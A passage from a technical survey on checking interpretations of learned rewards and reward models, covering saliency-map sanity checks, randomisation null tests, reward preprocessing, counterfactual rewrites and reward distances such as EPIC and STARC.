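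Saliency maps of a Breakout agent light up around a gap in the wall of bricks, and the first explanation was that the agent aims the ball at such gaps. If so, the gap should stay bright wherever it is. But it became dimmer when the experimenters moved the bricks to the left and brighter when they moved them to the right, and moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. A bright gap therefore isn't a reliable sign of aiming. This is an incomplete test of the agent, though, because the experimenters measured the map and not where the agent sent the ball.

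The second concerned Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, in which the score display was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own character. The experimenters fixed the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These interventions changed the agent's performance by different amounts but hardly changed the brightness of the display. Correlations between the two changes ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. So the map correctly indicated that the score affected the agent, but not how. The agent may have memorised which move to make at each score, since the game always unfolds in the same way. If so, a bright score display would mean something quite different here than it did in the Seaquest reward network.

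The third was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to grow brighter on the saliency map as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and brightness was weak at most, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. The grid-world study fits this conclusion well, since its saliency map prompted a correct guess that could be confirmed only by editing the inputs.

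### Simplifying the reward before plotting it

Shaping can hide a simple goal, so Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, suggest removing it before visualizing the reward. Their method searches for the potential Φ that makes the shaped reward R′ as simple as possible. They try one definition of simplicity that favours sparse rewards, with a low average |R′|, and another that favours smooth rewards, which change little from one step to the next.

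In the corridor, the average |R′| over the ten cell-action pairs is 4 for the shaped coin reward and 0.2 for the original. No other potential gives an average below 0.2, so the sparse version of the method would remove the bright spot in cell 3 and leave the coin.

The method worked well on rewards to which Jenner and Gleave had added shaping. In a 10 × 10 grid, it recovered something close to a single rewarded square, even after random shaping. It worked less well on learned rewards. Rewards learned from preferences still looked noisy, and the goal was only somewhat easier to see. Rewards from adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy against each other, were even further from the true reward. In mountain car, a task where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the method made learned rewards much simpler but didn't remove all the noise.

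Jenner and Gleave think that the remaining noise shows real errors in the learned rewards. This is convincing in mountain car, because the same method gave clean results for simple shaped versions of the true reward. Without knowing the true reward, an analyst couldn't easily tell such errors from a complicated goal. If the method returns a single bright square, that is partly because it is designed to find sparse rewards, so, as with the maximum margin prior, the result isn't evidence that the agent's goal is sparse.

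### Comparing two paths

Another approach is to show people examples of how the learned reward scores different behavior. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, 2024) presents two short paths that start from the same state, with the average reward of each. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, we might guess that the reward discourages swerving. The paper's algorithms look for informative pairs by scoring them on six criteria, such as how much the rewards differ, how similar the paths are and how short they are.

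The test used a reward that adversarial IRL had recovered from 1,000 demonstrations in a grid world where an agent rescues seven people from a burning building. A neural network took the place of the human reader. It learned from 800 pairs of paths, described by 46 hand-written features such as the average distance to an object, and then predicted the rewards of paths it hadn't seen.

The network's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Pairs from the best search algorithm were much more useful than random ones, so the explanations carried some information. The unexplained variation may be partly due to the reward itself, which often gave different values to apparently similar situations. Wehner and colleagues studied only one reward in one environment, and they acknowledge that people may not learn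 the way a network does.

Shaping can also make comparisons of short paths misleading. Under the shaped coin reward, a step from cell 2 to cell 3 earns 9 and a step from cell 2 to cell 1 earns 0. Comparing the two suggests that the agent wants to be in cell 3, because the path ends before the penalty for leaving that cell.

### Inside a language reward model

When a reward model scores text, we usually want to know about qualities such as helpfulness or length, which no single word carries. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, looks for the answer inside the network. The last step of a typical reward model is simple. It multiplies the network's final internal state h, a list of several thousand numbers, by a fixed list of weights w, the reward head:

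r = w·h + b.

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, h is the sum of the contributions from every component in every layer. Component attribution uses this to split the reward exactly into one contribution per component. Projecting an earlier layer's state onto w shows how much of the final preference has formed by that layer.

Activation patching tests a component's causal importance, which can differ from its contribution to the total. A component may add a lot that others would have supplied anyway, or add little itself but affect everything that later components do. Patching replaces the component's activity on the better of two responses with its activity on the worse one, and measures how the reward changes.

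Nadaf compared attribution and patching on Skywork and ArmoRM, two open reward models with about 8 billion parameters each. Attribution highlighted the end of the network, with one component of the last layer among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 response pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. Patching gave different results. In a Skywork helpfulness pair, the three largest attributions were in the last three layers, while the three largest patching effects were in the first two.

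The table gives the rank correlation between the two methods across all 64 components, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.45 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.26 |
| ArmoRM | −0.28 | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.03 |

Each correlation comes from a single response pair, so the exact values mean little. But we would expect high positive correlations if attribution were a good substitute for a causal test, and there are none.

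Nadaf's explanation is that other components can compensate for a missing late component, but nothing can replace the early layers. But patching has its own problems. Patching one first-layer component changed Skywork's reward by 30.3, while the rewards for the two responses in a helpfulness pair differ by only 6.4 on average. The swap probably disrupted the whole calculation instead of just making the better response look more like the worse one. Nadaf acknowledges that patching can put a network into states it wouldn't normally enter.

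### Rewriting the response

A more direct test is to change one quality of a response and see whether the reward changes, but it is hard to change only that quality. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4o rewrite the responses and found that it often changed other things too.

A counterfactual rewrite can mislead when it changes more than the feature being tested. One demonstration used film reviews, with typos added only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter shouldn't affect the reward, but when GPT-4o rewrote a review to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos. In one example the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered it.

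To solve this, the researchers have GPT-4o change the first letter and then change it back, and they compare the two rewrites. Neither rewrite has typos, so the typos no longer affect the comparison. In the example, both rewrites scored −5.6. The estimated effect of vowels stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added. The method is sure to work only if the unwanted changes are similar in both directions and don't interact with the quality being tested.

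When Reber and colleagues applied this method to leading reward models, length had much less effect than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested. Some of the "length bias" of reward models may therefore come from how people measured it.

These tests need someone to suggest which quality to change. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to make the suggestions. The model reads a prompt and two responses, then names behaviours that may explain why one response got a higher reward, such as working through a problem step by step. A second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. *RewardExplainer* uses these results to train the first model to produce more explanations that pass.

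They tested it on 300 new response pairs, with three explanations for each pair. The table shows the results for FsfairX, the reward model on which the explainer's best version had its highest pass rate. The last column comes from a different test, in which a language model reads the explanation and picks the response that fits it better. It shows how often the language model picked the response with the higher reward.

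| Source of explanations | Passed both edits | Fitted the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 75% |
| RewardExplainer before training on the edits | 32% | 74% |
| RewardExplainer after training on the edits | 48% | 92% |

Training on the edits clearly helped. But about a quarter of explanations would pass both edits if the edits moved the reward up or down at random, which makes the 48 per cent that passed after training less impressive. The two columns also show the difference between plausible and faithful explanations. After training, at least 43 per cent of explanations correctly described the higher-scoring response but failed at least one edit. Some failures may be due to poor rewriting, but in others the reward model probably wasn't rewarding the behaviour described.

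Passing is also a lenient standard, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a procedure that uses gradients to find the words that most influence the reward, then has GPT-4o rephrase them without changing the meaning. It repeats this until the reward model reverses its preference between two responses. Ordinary rewrites aren't designed to reverse preferences, but a reward can change for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under test, so a small change in the right direction may not be a response to that behaviour.

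One of He and colleagues' own examples has this problem. The prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed explanation is that the reward model gives higher rewards to responses that answer directly before adding context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse response raised its reward from 0.3 to 3.0. But that response had muddled the facts, even suggesting that cattle have wings, so the edit made it more accurate as well as more direct. The edit to the better response is more informative because it moved the statement that cattle can't fly to the end without changing the facts. The reward fell from 7.1 to 5.8.

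The explanations can still expose real flaws. In another example, two responses gave wrong solutions to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, and the reward model gave a higher reward to the one that showed its steps. Adding steps to the other response raised its reward by 1.3, and removing them from the higher-scoring one lowered its reward by 3.6.

He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair reward models. They added suspect features, such as padding or overconfident wording, to bad responses and trained the reward models to keep preferring the good ones. On a test of resistance to such features, FsfairX improved from 70.2 to 77.8 per cent. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8, so the explanations accounted for about 3 of the 7.6 points. For a newer Skywork model, the explanations added only 0.4 points over ordinary data.

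### From the reward network to the agent

An explanation of a reward network shows how it turns an input into a number, but an agent trained on those numbers may have learned something else. Leike and colleagues call such a mismatch the reward-result gap. Nadaf overlooks it in writing that a language model trained on a faulty reward model inherits the reward model's preferences exactly. Reber and colleagues are more careful, saying it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to some quality carries over to a language model trained on it.

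With IRL, the reward network is a guess about an agent that already exists. Even if we were certain that the network recovered from the burning-building demonstrations gives high values near the fire extinguisher, the demonstrator might care only about the people and pass the extinguisher on the way to them. To find out, we would have to move the extinguisher and see where the demonstrator goes.

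## Would the method return the same picture for a random network or a random agent?

A saliency map can look convincing even when the system behind it has learned nothing. Researchers can check for this with a randomisation test, which compares the real result with the same method's results on null models. These are systems that researchers have deliberately randomised or built without a goal. If the results are alike, the map probably doesn't reflect anything the real system learned. Randomisation tests are well known for saliency maps but rare for recovered rewards.

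### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency methods on networks that classify images, in two ways.

One test randomises a trained network. It replaces the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers and makes the saliency map again. It then randomises the next layer down as well, and so on until nothing the network learned is left. A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained.

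In the other test, they shuffled the labels among the training images, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven", and trained a new network until it got more than 95 per cent of these labels right. It could do so only by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map couldn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

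They measured the similarity of two maps with four scores. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels from most to least important, one with the plus and minus signs and one without. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two pictures, and the last score compares the directions of their edges. When they compared saliency maps with random noise, all four scores averaged within 0.005 of zero, so a high score indicates some resemblance.

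Plain gradient maps passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which shows which regions in the network's last image-processing layer raise the score of a class. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharper pictures than the plain gradient by discarding negative values during the calculation, failed. Its maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. For a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the maps before and after randomising every weight were virtually indistinguishable. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's maps by those from guided backpropagation, also failed.

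Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had lost their learned weights. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when signs were included. So the map depends on what the network learned, but someone looking at it could easily miss the difference.

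### Why the maps look right anyway

The maps that failed look a lot like the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector doesn't use a network, yet it highlights the bird because the bird has edges.

Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a one-layer network. A small filter slides over the image, and at each position the network outputs the filter's result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine positions around that pixel gave a positive result. The pattern of positive results is the same throughout an evenly coloured area, so the gradient is constant there. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge appears on the map whatever the weights are.

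If a method multiplies the gradient by the input, the shape of a handwritten digit is still visible in the result even when the gradient is random. The background pixels in these pictures have the value zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is.

We could test maps of a learned reward in the same way, by comparing them with maps of an untrained reward network and of one trained on shuffled rewards. For the Seaquest reward network, the comparison would show whether a network that had learned nothing also responds to the bright digits of the score display.

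### Good methods that fail and useless ones that pass

A saliency method can also fail because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map of a random network may highlight the digit, just as a correct map of the trained network does. They therefore designed tasks in which the two networks should respond to different things. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one, so it passed. The plain gradient also passed.

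Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation has to depend on the network it explains, but they suspect that a careful version of the test is too easy to pass to help us choose between methods. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, adds that a method may fail only because, on the task tested, the structure of an untrained network is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation, so a failure doesn't show that the method ignores the weights in general.

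The result also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tried four saliency methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs and found that the choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. For example, guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 but badly on Faster R-CNN. This is partly because EfficientDet-D0 lacks the units whose negative values guided backpropagation discards, so the method reduces to the plain gradient there.

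The similarity measure can mislead too. When Padmanabhan and colleagues randomised Faster R-CNN, some of its maps showed a checkerboard pattern, which raised their SSIM scores. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more serious problem. SSIM multiplies two terms, one of which is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If a method draws random dots, the two maps have a covariance of about zero and the term shrinks to C / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C). This is about as low as the expected score can go, and a low score counts as a pass. A program that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore do as well on this test as any method could. Plain gradient maps are noisy, which helps explain why they passed.

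Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful method should sometimes return a similar map after someone randomises part of a network. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful map leaves the lake dark both before and after the top layers are randomised. In another network, randomising a single layer left the scores for 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original scores, because some connections carry signals past that layer. Since the network was still doing much the same thing, its map should have been similar too.

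They then tested faithfulness by blurring the regions each map marked as important and measuring how much the network's prediction changed. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than the plain gradient, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

A method needs to pass this test only if the randomisation has removed what the map is supposed to show. If the map stays the same even then, it can't be showing what the network learned. But a method can pass and still produce a wrong map, since random dots also pass.

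### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity apparently predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

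*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Its first demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomised. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for signs that it distinguished positive from negative ones. Several patterns in its internal activity correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity, also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

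Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because different words still produce different activity in a random network, and the probe can learn which words tend to appear in good reviews. The probe found real information about sentiment that the network hadn't learned.

In its revised text, the paper separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong. Each has a counterpart in reward recovery:

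- Estimation error means that the result might change with another sample or another random seed, or if the analyst corrected for multiple tests. An IRL result based on a few short paths has this problem.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. If an analyst allows rewards only for cells, none will fit an agent that follows a moving coin.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as the coin and cell 5 do in the original corridor.
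- The last problem is measuring something other than what is claimed. A probe can show that a network's activity contains information about sentiment without showing that the network uses it. A reward can likewise predict an agent's steps without being what the agent pursues.

The paper's remedy for the simplest cases is a hypothesis test. The analyst chooses a score T that measures how well an explanation fits, applies the whole method to the real system and to B null models, and calculates

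p = (1 + number of null models with T at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

The null models can be networks with random weights in all or only some layers, partly trained networks, networks with scrambled internal activity, or networks paired with shuffled labels. Researchers can use each to answer a different question, so the paper recommends that they report which they used.

In the ordinary, trained BERT, probes on every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the copies. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already present in the words themselves.

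Another experiment tested whether the latitude and longitude of places could be read from a small language model's activity as it processed their names. The null models kept the trained word representations and had random weights only in the layers above. The word representations alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. By its final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the null models, even though the improvement itself was modest. A tiny p-value therefore shows that the method found something the null models lack, but not that the difference is large.

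### Tests on worms, rats and shoppers

Few IRL studies have run a test like this. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues, 2018), which studied the roundworm *C. elegans*, is the clearest example. Worms raised with food at 20°C move towards that temperature when placed on a surface warmer at one end. The researchers tracked the temperature each worm experienced and how fast it was changing, then used IRL to map which combinations of the two the worms seemed to favour. One bright band on the map suggested that the worms headed for 20°C, and another that they moved along lines of constant temperature.

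To check that these bands weren't due to chance, the researchers made 1,000 artificial records by shuffling the temperature readings while preserving how smoothly they changed. They ran IRL on every record and added up the values in the areas where the bands had appeared. The real worms scored higher than chance for both bands (p < 0.001).

Preserving the smoothness matters because a worm tends to keep going in the same direction, which could create a pattern without any preference for a temperature. But the null hypothesis was that the worms moved randomly with no strategy, so a simple reflex that turns the worm around when it gets too cold would also beat it. The researchers also seem to have chosen the areas after seeing the real map, which gives the real worms an advantage over the shuffled records. Searching each shuffled map for its own brightest bands would have been fairer.

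The comparisons between worms address a different worry, that the method might return the same map for any worm. Starved worms avoid the temperature they were raised at, and their map was darker at that temperature than at those around it. Worms without one type of temperature-sensing neuron moved towards the cold, and their map grew brighter as the temperature fell.

*Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* uses a more specific null, an agent that has a goal but no curiosity. The paper's method had estimated that rats had negative curiosity while choosing between options. To test whether it would also find negative curiosity in an agent without any, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations of an agent that chose only according to how likely it thought a reward was, then estimated its curiosity with the same method.

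Economists have been testing for much longer whether choices are consistent with maximising any utility function. Suppose a shopper buys basket A when basket B is cheaper, and later buys B when A is cheaper. No stable preferences under which more is better can explain both purchases. A theorem by Sydney Afriat gives the exact condition under which a set of purchases is consistent with maximising some utility function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes an analyst who applies this test first and then estimates the utility. Unlike in most IRL, the analyst can conclude that the agent isn't maximising any utility of the permitted kind.

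But random choices can also pass revealed preference tests. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) recounts that in 1962 Becker considered consumers who spend their budgets at random, and in 1987 Bronars examined how often such consumers would fail the tests. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), random choices would pass the weakest test about 43 per cent of the time and the strictest about once in 10 million.

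The comparison also has to use the score that people get. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) reports that none of 100 sets of random choices per person was perfectly consistent with maximising a utility, and concludes that its design reliably distinguishes optimising from random behaviour. But the people in the study weren't perfectly consistent either. They averaged 0.82 out of 1, so we would need to know how often random choices score at least 0.82.

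### Choosing a null for a recovered reward

There is no standard set of nulls for IRL, so the following comparison is a proposal that extends the salmon test to recovered rewards.

| Null | What it keeps | What a low p-value counts against | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled actions | How often the agent takes each action | Actions that don't depend on the situation | A reflex that responds to the situation |
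| Untrained policy with the same architecture | The network's structure and the environment | A map that would appear without training | A habit learned in training |
| Goal-free habit | Simple regularities, such as continuing in one direction | That habit | A more complicated habit |
| Agent with a known different goal | Skilled pursuit of a goal | A map that appears for any skilled agent | A goal similar to the claimed one |
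| Randomised reward features | The agent's real behaviour | A fit that any features would achieve | An agent with no goal |

Shuffling actions is the easiest control, but it can't help with our corridor agent, which always steps right. Every shuffled run is identical to the real one, so p = 1. This is correct, because nothing in the record shows that the agent's actions depend on where it is.

If an agent's actions vary, the shuffled actions have to be played out in the environment, because attaching them to the original cells would put impossible moves in the record. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) gives several valid ways to resample records from Markov decision processes. Shuffling can also make behaviour easier to predict. In *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, a standard learning model predicted animals'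 choices better after researchers shuffled the order of the trials, because shuffling removed the changes that came with learning.

An untrained policy shows what the architecture, the environment and the IRL method produce by themselves. If an untrained network in the corridor picks an action for each cell as if by tossing a coin, it will choose right in all five cells one time in 32, and IRL will then return the same map as for the real agent. If the network tends to pick the same action everywhere, this could happen nearly half the time. A convincing test therefore needs a larger environment.

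We already know that a trained agent isn't a random network, so beating this null shows only that the map depends on the training. An agent that had learned to walk to the right out of habit could also beat it.

To test whether the agent is following a habit, we can fit a simple rule to its behaviour, like the device rules that Orseau and colleagues used. We then generate new records from the rule and run IRL on them. As with their devices, a rule that is too detailed could copy the agent. We can partly avoid this by fitting the rule in some mazes and scoring both the rule and the recovered reward function in others.

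An agent with a known different goal is the most useful null for detecting a biased method. Suppose we train agents to fetch a key elsewhere in the maze, and their maps still highlight the coin. The coin may be at a junction that every agent passes through, or the method may favour dead ends. Unlike the other nulls, these agents also show whether the method can find a known goal, because their maps should highlight the key.

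The randomised-features test applies to methods that describe the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as distance to the coin. We reassign the features to states at random and fit the reward again to the same behaviour. If the fit is just as good, the original features explained nothing. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) runs a related test on a reward recovered from a language model, checking whether certain features contribute unusually much on selected examples compared with random ones. Neither test changes the agent, so neither can show what the method would return for an agent without a goal.

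### A worked example

Suppose an analyst records an agent in a maze of 100 squares and suspects, before running IRL, that it wants the coin. The score is the recovered reward on the coin's square minus the average over the maze, divided by the standard deviation across squares. Dividing makes the scale of the reward irrelevant, and the analyst uses the same rule in every run to choose among rewards that differ only by shaping. The real agent scores 4. The analyst then runs the whole method on 99 untrained policies, and three of them score 4 or more:

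p = (3 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.04.

The extra 1s count the real agent. If it were another untrained policy, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it would be in the top four at most 4 per cent of the time. Without the extra 1s, a result that no null run matched would have p = 0, which 99 runs can't justify. With them, the lowest possible p is 0.01.

This result means that a map so bright at the coin would be unusual for an untrained policy, not that there is a 96 per cent probability that the agent wants the coin. An untrained policy may not be the most plausible alternative, though. If the analyst repeats the test with 99 records from a fitted habit and 19 of them score at least 4, then p = 0.20, and the habit remains a reasonable explanation.

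The p-value also depends on whether the analyst thought of the coin before or after seeing the map. If the analyst picked the coin because its square was the brightest, each untrained policy should also be scored on its own brightest square. If 30 of the 99 untrained policies then score at least 4, p = 31/100 = 0.31, and the bright square is no longer surprising.

A low p-value against every null in the table still wouldn't resolve non-identifiability, so it couldn't tell us whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the coin's square. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network that copies its input to A and B and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, as does one that mentions only B. To tell them apart, we have to intervene, as we did by moving the coin in the corridor. If we set A to 1 while the input is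 0, the output becomes 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0.

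## How is the faithfulness of a recovered reward measured?

A recovered reward that beats random networks and goal-free agents reflects something about the real agent, but it may still be badly wrong. A measure of its accuracy should be high when the reward matches what produces the behaviour and low when the reward only looks right. Researchers have proposed several measures, but an unfaithful reward can score well on each of them.

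### Deletion and retraining

Explainable AI, the study of how to explain what machine learning systems do, has its own tests of faithfulness. A deletion test blanks the pixels of an image in order of importance, as ranked by a saliency map, and records how fast the network's output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. If the map is faithful, the output should fall early in the deletion test and rise early in the insertion test.

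A good score shows that removing the marked pixels changes the output. But, as with the blurred game screens, the output may fall just because the altered picture is strange. The output may also rise instead of falling. When Michaud and colleagues removed the goal block from their grid world, the reward network's output rose to nearly 1. A test that counted only falls would have rated the block as unimportant, although the network had learned to respond to it.

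In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which tests a ranking of pixels on a network that is used to seeing blanks. It blanks the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test picture, then trains a new network on the altered pictures. If accuracy falls further than it does after blanking random pixels, the highest-ranked pixels were informative. Several popular saliency methods did no better than a random ranking.

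However, ROAR measures a new network, not the one we wanted to explain. Suppose we erased the score display from every Seaquest picture and trained a new reward network on the edited pictures. The new network might predict points just as well from enemies disappearing, so ROAR would give the display low importance even though the original network relied on it.

None of these tests uses human approval, which Jacovi and Goldberg exclude from measures of faithfulness. Someone who approves of a reward map is only confirming that it matches their own guess about the agent.

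### Correlation with a known reward

When we know the agent's real reward, for instance because we programmed the agent to plan with it, we can compare the recovered reward with it directly. The simplest measure is the correlation between the two rewards over a set of steps.

The corridor has ten possible steps, one for each cell and action. The shaped coin reward, which adds 9 for entering cell 3 and subtracts 10 for leaving it, has a correlation of 0.08 with the original coin reward. The reward for moving right has a correlation of 0.5. A wrong goal therefore scores higher on plain correlation than a reward that leads to exactly the same behaviour as the right one.

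Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, solve this by removing the shaping before they calculate the correlation. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first replaces each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently at random. A potential in cell 3 raises the reward for entering the cell but lowers the average reward for leaving it, and the formula makes the two changes cancel. For the step from cell 2 to cell 3, the shaped reward is 9, the average reward for leaving cell 3 is −8, the average for leaving cell 2 is 2, and the overall average is 0. The result is 9 − 0.9 × 8 − 2 = −0.2, the same as for the unshaped reward.

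EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite rewards and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. The shaped coin reward is now at distance 0 from the original, and the reward for moving right is at distance 0.5.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one instead of the other, even if the transitions change. But the limit is loose. For the coin reward and the moving-right reward, it is over 350, although no return in the corridor can exceed 10 and the actual loss is zero. The distance would have to be below about 0.0014 to guarantee a loss of less than 1.

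The guarantee also depends on which steps the analyst includes in the comparison. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot in a maze, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on steps from an agent moving at random, smaller than that of any learned reward they tested. The distance was 0.397 on steps from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which reached the spot more often.

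We can make the same mistake in the corridor. If the state records the coin's position but the coin is in cell 5 in every step we compare, the distance between the coin reward and the cell 5 reward is 0. The distance is 0.71, the same as for two unrelated rewards, if we include steps with the coin in each of the five cells equally often. We can't include every possible step in a large environment, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that the exact calculation is feasible only in small ones.

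### Distances that limit the worst case

EPIC ignores the environment's transitions, so it treats a reward for landing in cell 5 and a reward for trying to get there as different even on a floor where both lead to the same behaviour. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances that use the transitions, including the one Skalse and Abate used to study wrong behavioural models. A STARC distance removes shaping and S′-redistribution from each reward, divides each by its overall size, and measures how far apart the results are.

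One version removes the shaping by calculating how much better each action is than a random choice, assuming all later actions are random. Under the coin reward, going right is worth 1.10 more than a random choice in cell 4 but only 0.11 more in cell 1. Under the reward for moving right, it is worth 0.5 more in every cell. The table compares three rewards with the coin reward in the original corridor. The STARC distances use the version that removes shaping this way, and are halved so that opposite rewards are at distance 1.

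| Reward compared with the coin reward | Plain correlation | EPIC distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin reward shaped in cell 3 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance sets a bound on regret, the return an agent loses by following the wrong reward. Suppose R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. If someone switches from π₁ to π₂ for that reason, the loss under R₁ is at most

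U × (highest return − lowest return) × d(R₁, R₂),

where both returns are under R₁ and U is a constant for the environment. They also prove that some such switch loses at least a smaller constant times the same quantity. So a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

For example, we saw that under the reward for moving right, always turning back at cell 4 scores higher than moving at random. From cell 1, switching from random movement to always turning back would lower the coin return from 1.05 to 0, a drop equal to 14 per cent of the possible range.

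In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC correlated with regret at 0.78 and the corresponding STARC distance at 0.86. Estimates in larger environments are less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, so they may be good enough for comparing candidates, but not for deciding whether one candidate is close to the true reward.

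These distances all require a known reward. Jenner and Gleave point out that without one, EPIC can only group learned rewards that resemble each other, and cannot be used to check whether any of them is correct. Gleave and colleagues suggest that larger groups are more likely to be right, since several methods have reached a similar answer. That is reasonable if the methods are independent, but methods that all favour sparse rewards could agree on the wrong square.

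It's also easy to compare a recovered reward with the wrong known reward. Suppose engineers trained the corridor agent to fetch the coin, but it learned only to move right. A method that correctly returned "moving right" would be at an EPIC distance of 0.5 from the training reward, while one that wrongly returned "the coin" would get a perfect score. Agents that plan with a reward we gave them make a better benchmark, because we know what they are pursuing.

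### Predicting what the agent does next

For most agents the true reward is unknown, so analysts test the recovered reward's predictions instead. They fit a reward to part of the record of the agent's behaviour and measure how probable it makes the agent's actions in the rest. This exposes rewards that fit only the quirks of the first part. If the reward predicts the remaining actions well, it summarises the agent's behaviour in conditions like those in the record.

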